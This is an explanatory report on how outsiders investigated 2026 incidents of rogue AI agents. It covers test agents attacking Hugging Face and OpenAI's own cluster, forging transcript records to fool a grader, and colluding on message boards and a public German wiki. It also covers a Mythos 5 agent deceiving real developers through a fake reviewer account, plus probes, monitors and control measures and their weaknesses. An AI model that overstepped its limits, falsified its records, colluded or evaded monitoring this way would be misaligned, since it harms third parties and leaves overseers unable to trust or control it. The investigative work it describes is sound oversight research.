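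The main alternative is to read activations, most simply with a linear probe. Researchers record a model's activations on examples of, say, honest and deceptive answers, and find weights that separate the two groups. The probe then computes a score for each new answer:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. If the score passes a threshold, the probe raises an alarm. This calculation takes far less compute than running the model, and it doesn't require the model to write anything. Taylor and colleagues report in *Loss of Oversight* that companies have begun to use simple probes in some products, but the paper does not consider such methods mature enough to make up for what other forms of oversight may lose.

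The UK AI Security Institute's research on sandbagging shows why. According to *Rogue AI agents*, probes for deception at first did well on tasks where a monitor without access to the model's internals got worse as the difficulty rose. The probes also got worse on larger models and harder tasks. A probe can only recognise patterns that resemble its training examples, which someone has to label correctly. If models come to reason in concepts that people don't have, nobody will know what to label. The experts in *Loss of Oversight* also disagreed about how far that will happen.

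Activations are also harder to share than reasoning text. The outside investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face relied heavily on the agents' reasoning text, which anyone with permission can read on an ordinary computer. To use probes, they would have needed access to the model or a recording of its activations, which someone would have had to set up before the attack.

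## How outsiders investigated 1,200 agents after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. OpenAI later let three outside researchers examine the agents' transcripts, which record each agent's reasoning text, actions and results. The researchers published their findings, along with an account of what they had missed, misread or never seen.

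### The attack and the missing monitors

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

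On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task began leaving messages in an internal service that supplied all the agents with software. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that 53 agents had posted there within three hours. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

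Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing the test and expected a grader to check their transcripts and reject any flag that came from a shortcut. They spent days looking for ways to fool this grader, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first night and received full marks.

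OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking requests to measure everything the models could do. It also ran the test without the standing instructions its products give a model, the second model that reviews risky actions, or the monitor that reads the models' reasoning text. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is for the version in use in late August, after weeks of studying the attack, so the July version might have done worse.

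Monitoring also requires someone to act on the warnings, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff had not acted on earlier ones. A team noticed an agent using an earlier message board in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity in an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents overloaded the software service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the old board, and resumed testing on 7 July.

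Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems six days later and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

### The terms

On 28 July METR, a nonprofit evaluator, published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate incidents like this one. The next day it reached an agreement with OpenAI for a much smaller investigation. Two of the three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. The table compares the investigators' access with METR's proposal, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises it.

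| METR's proposal | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered about 5% of the agents, but not the research model behind the other 95% |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most of them on the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

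OpenAI agreed to let the investigators ask seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had requested the last question. The investigators could not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also could not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies.

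The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. Fortune (2026) describes the investigation as covering only that last week.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except an outline of the scope and terms. If it removed something important and the two sides could not agree how to describe it, the removal had to be disclosed in a statement at the top. In that statement, Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cuts marked in the text. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and they changed some of the emphasis and tone in response.

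The investigators gave OpenAI a private version of their report with more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning text. OpenAI allowed only 30 of them in the public version to protect its intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased others. They marked every paraphrase and flagged the parts they were unsure of, but readers trying to judge what an agent intended would still be better off with its exact words.

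METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but the investigators used free computing credits from OpenAI, which they estimated were worth about $400,000.

### Checking whether the transcripts were complete

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. It first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 additional transcripts. Late on the final day, they also received a full copy of the board, which had 1.2 million entries.

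Most of those entries were pieces of files that agents had split up in order to post them. About 63,000 were ordinary messages. The board was part of a much larger data store, and the investigators worked with an OpenAI researcher to check the other 18.8 million entries, which didn't look like deliberate communication.

The transcripts were a bigger worry because OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of the break-in. That was a reasonable way to find the culprits, but it was poorly suited to learning what the other agents were doing. On their second visit, the investigators therefore drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI searched harder and traced six, then ran a larger check, which suggested that the transcripts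 held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

OpenAI invited the investigators back a third time and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it had used a simple search for any agent that had interacted with the board. The investigators repeated their test with 100 new messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that posted each one, and another six to an agent, or to a program an agent had written, but not to a particular moment. They could not trace the remaining message.

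The investigators concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of it because many had gaps.

A sample of 100 is small, but it roughly supports this. If a share p of all messages came from agents missing from the collection, the chance of drawing at most one such message in 100 is

(1 − p)^100 + 100p(1 − p)^99

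This falls to 5% when p is about 0.047, so by the same standard as the rule of three, the missing agents wrote at most about 4.7% of the messages. A claim of 95% is fair, but "well over 95%" is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports.

The method counts messages rather than agents, so the estimate could leave out an agent that read the board and acted on it without posting. It also covers only the main board. An AI system did the tracing, though a person can check a match by comparing the message with the recorded action.

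With the fuller collection, the investigators corrected some earlier mistakes. Many messages contained the word "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Messages that made no sense alone became clear once the investigators could see what the writer had been doing and who had responded.

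The transcripts did not show when each action took place, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to look up the time. They tested this method by hiding known times and predicting them. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

### What stayed out of reach

After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had powered most of the agents. It told the investigators that its own researchers could not use the model either. This was a sensible precaution, but nobody could then rerun the test with one detail changed, such as an instruction to report impossible tasks. Such experiments would be needed to learn what would have made the agents stop, because the transcripts show only what they did in July.

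The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's computers and had to request each set of data. They couldn't explain why a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. All eleven agents that the analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. The investigators suspect that some outside process shut the agents down, but they don't know what it was. They might have been able to identify it from records of the machines that ran the agents.

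The agents remained active after the agreed period. Between 13 and 19 July they turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. Outsiders did not examine this break-in, although it was arguably the more serious one for a company worried about losing control of its systems.

There is also some doubt about the message board, because agents had administrator rights on the machines that hosted it by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed. They think it unlikely that anyone altered the board in a way that mattered, though they could not check the final day.

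OpenAI's system sometimes returned an agent's computer to an earlier state, which erased the agent's recent activity from its transcript. The investigators estimate that they lost 3 to 4% of the agents' activity this way. One agent found messages on the board that it had written but did not remember sending.

Agents also communicated through channels other than the main board, including outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through its software service. This estimate was consistent with what the investigators saw, but they did not check it carefully. Their transcript searches suggest that the other channels carried a small minority of the traffic.

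### Records that agents had altered

The agents expected a grader to read their transcripts, so many of them tried to change what it would find there. At least a fifth showed a clear interest in doing so, and some succeeded. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained false records of what an agent had done or what the computer had returned.

All the false records the investigators found came from small experiments and were easy to spot. In one, an agent told its computer to display a word, and the transcript showed a different word as the output. They found no agent that had used a false record to hide part of the attack, and none that had managed to change the record of its earlier actions.

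The investigators found these false records only on the third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed them. The search that found them also missed several cases, so the true figure is probably somewhat above 7%.

The agents' written reasoning helped to expose them. They wrote openly about their aims and apparently didn't try to disguise their reasoning, so a false entry could appear next to a passage celebrating the successful test. A model that reasoned in numbers would have left only the false entry. The agents also seem to have been trying to deceive the grader, not people. An agent that expected a human investigator might be more careful about both its reasoning and its false entries.

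Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect forgery would be undetectable. They argue that agents would have had to progress from crude tests to flawless concealment, and that investigators should have found some of the steps in between. This inference is reasonable because the agents shared their discoveries on a board the investigators could read, but it would be weaker for agents that worked in private.

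OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that agents tried to tamper with their records, but says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 altered transcripts, unless the graders and monitors use a different log from the one OpenAI gave the investigators. If they do, comparing the two logs would be a good way to look for forgeries, but neither report describes anyone doing this.

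In October METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as any other security-critical system. At a minimum, an agent should not be able to reach the software that writes its transcript.

### AI systems as investigators

Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. If the average was only one million, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read 1,300 of them. The investigators had six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI raised their usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

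These analysts searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or helping other agents. They rated what they found and wrote summaries, often by directing more agents. The human investigators then read selected passages and tried to check the most important claims.

The analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to absorb much of the material on large joint projects or on how the agents organised themselves into teams. Both subjects are important for understanding a group of agents, which can fail in ways that tests of single agents miss.

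The analysts also made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues believe a competent person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

A subtler problem was that the analysts tended to adopt the agents' point of view. In one case, an agent had used a stolen login to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and had labelled the change as something harmless. The analyst's summary did not make clear that the label was deceptive. When the investigators had a second analyst review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. One of its reasons was that other agents on the board had approved the behaviour.

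The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol as an analyst, and the same model had powered some of the agents on the board, including some that took part in the attack. The analyst may therefore accept the same excuses the agents did, and checking with a second copy won't correct a bias that both share. The analyst might also mislead the investigators deliberately. They did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have.

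This affects some findings much more than others. When an analyst reports that an agent posted a particular message, a person can look up the message. The findings about the size of the board, the timing of the attack and the existence of altered records are therefore fairly reliable.

Findings that something did not happen are weaker, because checking them would mean reading everything. Wijk and colleagues report only rare and weak signs that agents tried to avoid detection by people. They also report three to six cases where an agent briefly considered alerting a human, and none where an agent did so. An analyst that overlooked or excused such passages would have produced the same results.

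Future investigators could measure this weakness by planting invented examples in the transcripts and counting how many the analysts find. They could also use an unrelated model to analyze the transcripts. A company unwilling to send its transcripts to a competitor could run another developer's open-weight model on its own machines.

### Were the terms too restrictive?

The obvious complaint is that OpenAI chose the period, agreed to the questions, supplied the evidence, could make cuts to the report, and decides whether to invite the same people back. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, points out that the makers of nuclear and aircraft systems also care about their intellectual property but still give outsiders access.

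Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a damaging report might discourage other companies from letting outsiders in. These concerns influenced some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They describe OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and the exercise as an excellent precedent, and they see great value in bringing outsiders in while a company is still working out what happened.

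The three visits support both sides. OpenAI did not have to invite the investigators back, and each time it did, they learned something that changed the report. But if they had stopped after the original two days, they would have published a report based on less than a third of the relevant activity, without knowing that any transcripts were false. They did warn OpenAI in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

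Their report also differs from OpenAI's account on why the agents attacked. OpenAI names the search for answers online as a primary driver, although it too describes the agents' efforts to satisfy the imagined grader. The outsiders concluded that the agents were mostly trying to understand the grader. This difference matters for prevention because keeping answers off the internet would do little to stop agents that already have them, whereas telling the agents how the scoring works might stop them.

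The investigation's narrow scope seems to have done more harm than the redactions. Readers can see where the investigators marked a redaction, but the investigators made no findings on questions that OpenAI had ruled out, including whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI researchers told them that the models involved had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May, but the investigators had no mandate to follow this up.

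Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says it refused to answer, according to a September article in Fortune (2026) about another improvised message board, this one on a public German wiki. Voluntary access gave outsiders a good view of one week, but investigators who rely on it cannot compel a company to show them the weeks before and after. This is the main argument for official inquiries with legal powers.

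### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced a first set of changes in August. It is isolating test environments more strictly, and it now requires monitoring of reasoning text whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

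In November, OpenAI added in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

| Measure | Does it require understanding the agents? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| No live internet access in frontier training, and stricter isolation elsewhere | No | Leaving no other way out |
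| A stop order that takes effect within 35 seconds | Not once someone has given the order | Someone deciding to give it |
| A pause if staff cannot rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes | Only enough to raise the alert | Reliable alerts, and staff who follow the rule |
| Monitoring of reasoning text and actions | Yes | Readable reasoning and accurate records |
| Training models to stop safely and distrust unauthorised instructions | Yes, to know whether it has worked | Tests that resemble real use |

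Cutting off an agent's internet access works equally well when nobody can read its reasoning, but it is hard to do completely. The July agents had no direct internet access, yet they got out through a service that OpenAI had provided for another purpose. OpenAI now puts two independent network barriers around high-risk work, so that a single flaw should not let an agent out, and has its strongest models continually test the containment.

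That caution is justified. In September another research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

Being able to stop agents quickly is useful when they work much faster than people, but in July the delay came before anyone gave the order to stop. Agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI began stopping the test on 19 July. A system that could halt them in 35 seconds would have made no difference during those eight days.

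Stopping a model's output also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Stolen passwords still work, and programs the agent started may keep running. One of the 100 messages in the investigators' sample came from such a program and appeared on the board about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended.

The 30-minute rule addresses the delay more directly. When a severe alert comes in, staff have to pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false. They don't have to work out what the agents are doing or why. On 27 June, the people on call correctly linked an alert to agents using a message board but let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause the test if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. The rule will sometimes interrupt harmless research, and busy staff may be tempted to declare an alert false to get back to work.

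Monitoring needs the most computing power and the most interpretation. The Next Web reports that OpenAI has accepted a 20% increase in computing for its new safety monitoring. The monitor can detect an agent planning an attack before the agent reaches any barrier, but it relies on reasoning text, which is becoming less informative in newer models, and on the kind of records that agents altered in July. In October, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research reported finding several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring during three weeks of trying to defeat it.

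## What outsiders learned from agent messages on a public wiki

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI for every transcript they read. Other researchers, who had no access to OpenAI, found about 18,000 messages that its agents had posted on a public wiki run by someone else. The wiki kept its own record of the messages, and OpenAI could not control who read it.

The site was DSEwiki, a 25-year-old German wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026) published their findings on 4 September in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*.

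### Finding, dating and sorting the messages

After the attack on Hugging Face, the group searched the web for signs of other agents. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that they asked the AI model Kimi K3 what kinds of website software an agent might be able to write to. Its list included early wikis, and the group checked its suggestions with a script.

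A wiki's edit history shows when each change happened. DSEwiki also keeps the text of every edit longer than 64 characters, even if a moderator later deletes the page, so the group could rebuild most of the deleted pages.

The history shows agents posting lists of useful links from 24 May. On 2 June a human moderator removed the posts as spam. On 16 June the agents began writing to each other directly, and they made about 13,000 edits over the next week. On 19 June one agent noticed that somebody was deleting pages and made a backup. The edits stopped abruptly on 22 June and resumed briefly on 1 and 2 July.

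The messages carried about 3,700 different signatures, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). This count only roughly indicates the number of agents, since an agent can use several names or share one with others. The group's public archive sorts the edits by day, page and name. Sorting by page is probably the most useful, because many page titles referred to the question the agents were working on, such as wages in construction.

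### Who was posting

No single clue proved that the agents belonged to OpenAI. The table lists the main clues, which come from the group's report and Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters article, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

| Clue | Why it pointed to OpenAI | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About half the accounts had names like "OpenAIResearcher" | The agents may have known who was running them | Anyone can choose such a name, and a model can be wrong about its origin |
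| Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud | OpenAI sometimes uses Azure | So do many other companies |
| Internet addresses linked to OpenAI visited the wiki from 21 June | Staff seemed to be examining the posts | They might have been looking into another company's agents |
| The edits stopped a day after the first of those visits | Somebody able to stop the agents may have seen the posts | The task might have ended anyway |

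The clues are much stronger together. A prankster could have invented the names, but would have had trouble getting OpenAI's staff to visit and then stopping at the right moment. The wiki publicly logs its visitors' addresses, and 33 addresses linked to OpenAI appeared on 26 June alone.

OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own. If it had denied this, outsiders could have made a good case that they were, but would have struggled to prove it. OpenAI publishes the names and internet addresses of its official web crawlers, which helps site owners recognise them. But some of the agents on the wiki connected through other cloud companies or an anonymity network, so the published list could not identify them.

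### What the agents were doing

Von Arx and colleagues worked out from the messages that the agents were taking a timed test in looking things up online, usually with five questions. One agent had nearly 16 minutes for the first question, a break of about 43 minutes, and then only 65 seconds for the next question. Agents that had already found an answer posted it for others to use. The short time limits would explain why they found this worthwhile.

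The agents had permission to read the web but not to write on it, so the posts were unauthorised. Some messages also discussed how to get around other restrictions or avoid detection. The group concluded that these agents were probably not the ones that attacked Hugging Face, although the two episodes overlapped.

The group could not tell whether the agents were being trained or only tested. If they were being trained, a grader may have rewarded answers copied from the wiki, which would have made future copying more likely. Willison asks how so many agents found the same obscure site, and suggests that training could have built knowledge of the wiki into the model, so that each new agent started with it. OpenAI could check this against its training records, but outsiders can't determine it from the wiki's history.

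The group also could not read the agents' reasoning text, which would have been much better evidence of motive. A post with advice on avoiding detection shows that an agent wrote the advice, but not whether the agent understood that it was breaking a rule. The purpose of the test is also easy to mistake. Ars Technica described it as probably a test of hacking ability, but the questions in the posts were about things like wage statistics.

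### OpenAI's response

OpenAI first said it could not respond to a report it had not seen. Seetharaman and Satter's sources said company officials had known about the wiki for weeks but kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. The sources also said some people at OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. The company denied that its legal team had discouraged one.

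On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to several websites. In the statement, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints in full, the company said it had considered this a case of misalignment "similar to the ones we'd shared". It said it had treated misalignment mainly as a research question to cover in publications and had no standard for reporting individual incidents, but it promised to publish one.

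This explanation has some merit, since OpenAI had already described agents using the internet in unintended ways. But the wiki's owner could not learn from those general descriptions whose agents had filled it with messages. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, writes that the European Commission received a report about the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when. Nolan also quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, who says that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events.

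### The search for more sites

Within hours of the report, other people were using it to look for more messages. A German researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and phrases. He belongs to a volunteer group that had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites by 10 September, as Axios reports in *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these finds were a handful of posts, and many lacked independent confirmation. The volunteers could not link most of the sites to a particular company.

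Agents left some traces in places that don't resemble message boards. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that agents made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher. At Vanderbilt University, a public page of website statistics showed that agents had requested one news article tens of thousands of times. Their requests also contained searches for FBI crime statistics, which were recorded in the publicly readable log.

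Searching for known names and phrases works well to find more of the same agents. It would miss agents that write differently, and agents that only read pages usually leave traces the public can't see. The method also gets less reliable once the names are public, because a prankster can copy them. Edits dated before 4 September are therefore better evidence than later ones.

### The UK institute's alarm

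In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had an advantage over the wiki researchers because it ran the agents itself and had their transcripts. But it had no monitor designed to follow the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring raised the alarm when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

UK AISI tested seven models on two simulated computer networks, in a total of 122 runs. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It found 19 actions that went outside the test, spread over 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

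In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent mistook two real developers for part of the exercise. It offered one of them a software fix that contained malicious code. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, spotted the code and warned the developer publicly. The agent denied the accusation and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Demir briefly doubted his own conclusion and did not realise he was arguing with an AI system. The developer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

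The agents also left traces of working together on GitHub, the site where they had posted the code. In one run, a Mythos 5 agent created 145 code repositories and left a login credential where anyone could find it. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that agents in separate runs then found the credential, took over the same account and used a shared repository as a message board. One of them was running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a different company's model. GitHub could see all this activity on its own servers, but it had no way of knowing that the runs were meant to be separate.

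The institute used automated tools and human analysts to review 212,840 messages and reconstruct the incident. The transcripts showed things that nobody on GitHub could have known. Willison's (2026) note on the institute's technical report reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which the agent planned to delay the second account's comment so that the comment would look independent. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, published by iTnews, quotes another passage in which the agent considered it more likely that GitHub was "genuinely real". The agent still seems to have believed that the developers were part of the exercise, and the institute could not establish how far the agent understood that it was deceiving real people.

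The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July and the alarm came on the morning of 28 July, so detection took up to three days. It might have taken longer if the agent had not used Tor. The team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alarm, and within an hour it had ended every run and isolated the machines. In *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in that summer's incidents was a lack of monitoring.

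The institute knew how many runs it had started, so it could also calculate a rate. If each run used one model, nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) went outside the test, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). The runs were not independent, because some agents built on what others had left behind, and in several runs the instructions wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution. The rates would therefore be a poor guide to ordinary use.

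### Counting incidents from public posts

Most people who use AI agents never publish their transcripts, but some post screenshots when an agent does something alarming. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) tried to collect these reports systematically. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute funded the study.

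Researchers gathered about 3.4 million posts from the social network X, covering October 2025 to March 2026. Each post mentioned AI along with deception, disobedience or shock, and included either an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap AI model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. A score of 5 meant there was clear evidence that an agent had hidden something or acted against its user's wishes, and an ordinary mistake was a less likely explanation. After the researchers removed experiments and merged duplicate reports, 698 incidents scored 5 or more.

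On a sample of 52 posts, Opus agreed with the human consensus slightly more than the two human reviewers had agreed with each other. This is reassuring about the scoring, but the sample was small and the reviewers could judge only what the posts showed. About three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9. In the highest-scoring incident, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code. Many others involved deleted files or false claims to have finished a job, where it is hard to tell deception from incompetence.

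The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, or 4.9 times as many. To see why this doesn't show that agents were behaving worse, it helps to write the count as a product:

reported incidents = N × p × q

Here N is the number of times people use agents, p is the chance that an agent misbehaves in one use, and q is the chance that somebody notices, posts the evidence and has the post counted. If N grew by a factor of 2.45 and q doubled, the count would rise by a factor of 4.9 with no change in p. Shaffer Shane and colleagues partly allow for changes in posting habits by noting that the total number of posts passing the first filter grew only by a factor of 1.7. Greater use of agents could still explain the remaining factor of about 2.9, but nobody outside the AI companies knows N.

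q also depends on who posts. X has many programmers and AI enthusiasts, so coding agents are probably overrepresented and agents in hospitals or schools underrepresented. Employees often can't publish transcripts that contain their company's data. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count. This seems right, although fake screenshots and mistakes misread as incidents inflate the count.

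The centre now keeps a running count of incidents, called the Loss of Control Observatory. It recorded 306 in July 2026, up from 158 in June, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The July figure is close to the 319 recorded in the last month of the original study, so if the criteria stayed the same, much of the near-doubling reflects a low count in June. News of the Hugging Face attack in late July may also have made people more likely to post.

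Databases built from news articles have different problems, including duplicate entries and conflicting dates. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated incident monitor with more than one entry for the German wiki. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the events to spring 2024, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates them to May 2023. The monitor also lists the Observatory's July statistics as an incident, under the title *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Anyone who counted entries would count the wiki at least twice and would also count a press story about incident statistics.

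A smaller collection checked by people can avoid such errors, but it still contains only what somebody noticed. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. No agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. Such cases may be rare, but an agent that succeeded would also be the least likely to be listed.

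## Finding the cause of a failure in a group of agents

Public incident reports usually describe what one agent did. When several agents work together, someone also has to find out which of them caused the failure and at what point, a task researchers call failure attribution. Experiments suggest that complete logs from every agent are often not enough to do this.

### A late delivery with four reasonable logs

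Suppose a furniture company in Chicago uses four agents to handle its orders. A hotel in Leeds emails to ask for 600 chairs by 04/03, which in Britain means 4 March. The chairs arrive on 28 March.

| Agent | What its log shows | What would have saved the order |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | It copied the order accurately, including the date 04/03 | Writing "4 March" |
| Planning | It set a deadline of 3 April, reading the date the American way | Asking the hotel what the date meant |
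| Shipping | It chose the cheapest route that met the deadline | Nothing it had reason to do |
| Checking | It confirmed that the chairs would arrive six days before the deadline | Comparing the booking with the hotel's email |

A step is decisive if correcting it would have changed the outcome. Three steps in handling this order qualify, and under a rule that the earliest one is the cause, the intake agent is at fault. *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, discussed below, instead treats a later agent's failure to catch a mistake as the decisive step if catching it was that agent's job. Under that rule, the checking agent is at fault if it was supposed to read the original email. The company might sensibly fix both steps, but it can't determine from a log which one to call the cause.

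The error began as an ambiguity. The planning agent turned it into a definite date, and the last two agents treated that date as a fact. Nobody noticed until the hotel called on 4 March, and by then the agents might have misread many other orders.

Some failures have no single decisive step. If the shipping agent had also misread the email independently, correcting only the planning agent might not have saved the order. Investigators would have to correct both steps at once to see any difference. With 20 suspicious steps, they can test each correction alone in 20 reruns, but testing every pair takes another 190.

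A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could interact. Ten agents make 45 pairs, and 1,200 agents, about the number on the message board in the Hugging Face attack, make 719,400. Most of those pairs may never exchange a message, but an investigator needs some record to rule them out as the cause of a failure.

### How often AI models find the decisive step

In 2025 researchers released Who&When, a set of failures for testing whether AI models can find the cause of a failure in a group of agents. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), its 184 logs come from teams of agents attempting general research and web tasks. Software assembled the teams behind 126 of the logs, and people designed the one team behind the other 58. Human experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log, reaching agreement over several rounds.

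The researchers compared three ways of using a language model as the investigator: having it read the whole log at once, judge the steps one at a time, or repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the error. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases. Finding the step that contained the error was much harder. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives the best original results for this task as 25.5% for the automatically assembled teams and 8.8% for the team designed by people.

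Who&When recorded what agents wrote but not what they were given to read. In the chair order, such a log would show a deadline of 3 April without the email that made it wrong. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judge in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that developers could not reliably find the cause from the outputs alone in at least 21% of the Who&When cases. They therefore collected 220 new failures from three agent systems, with each agent's inputs, outputs and tool records, and the design of the whole system. The table shows how often their AI investigator was right when it was also given the correct answer to the original task.

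| What the investigator had | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and system design | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| The complete log | 66% | 30% |
| The complete log and the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

With complete logs, the investigator found the step that caused the failure nearly twice as often, but it still missed about two-thirds of these steps. Real investigators may not have the correct answer to the task, and without it, even the version that could rerun the system found only 27.6% of the steps.

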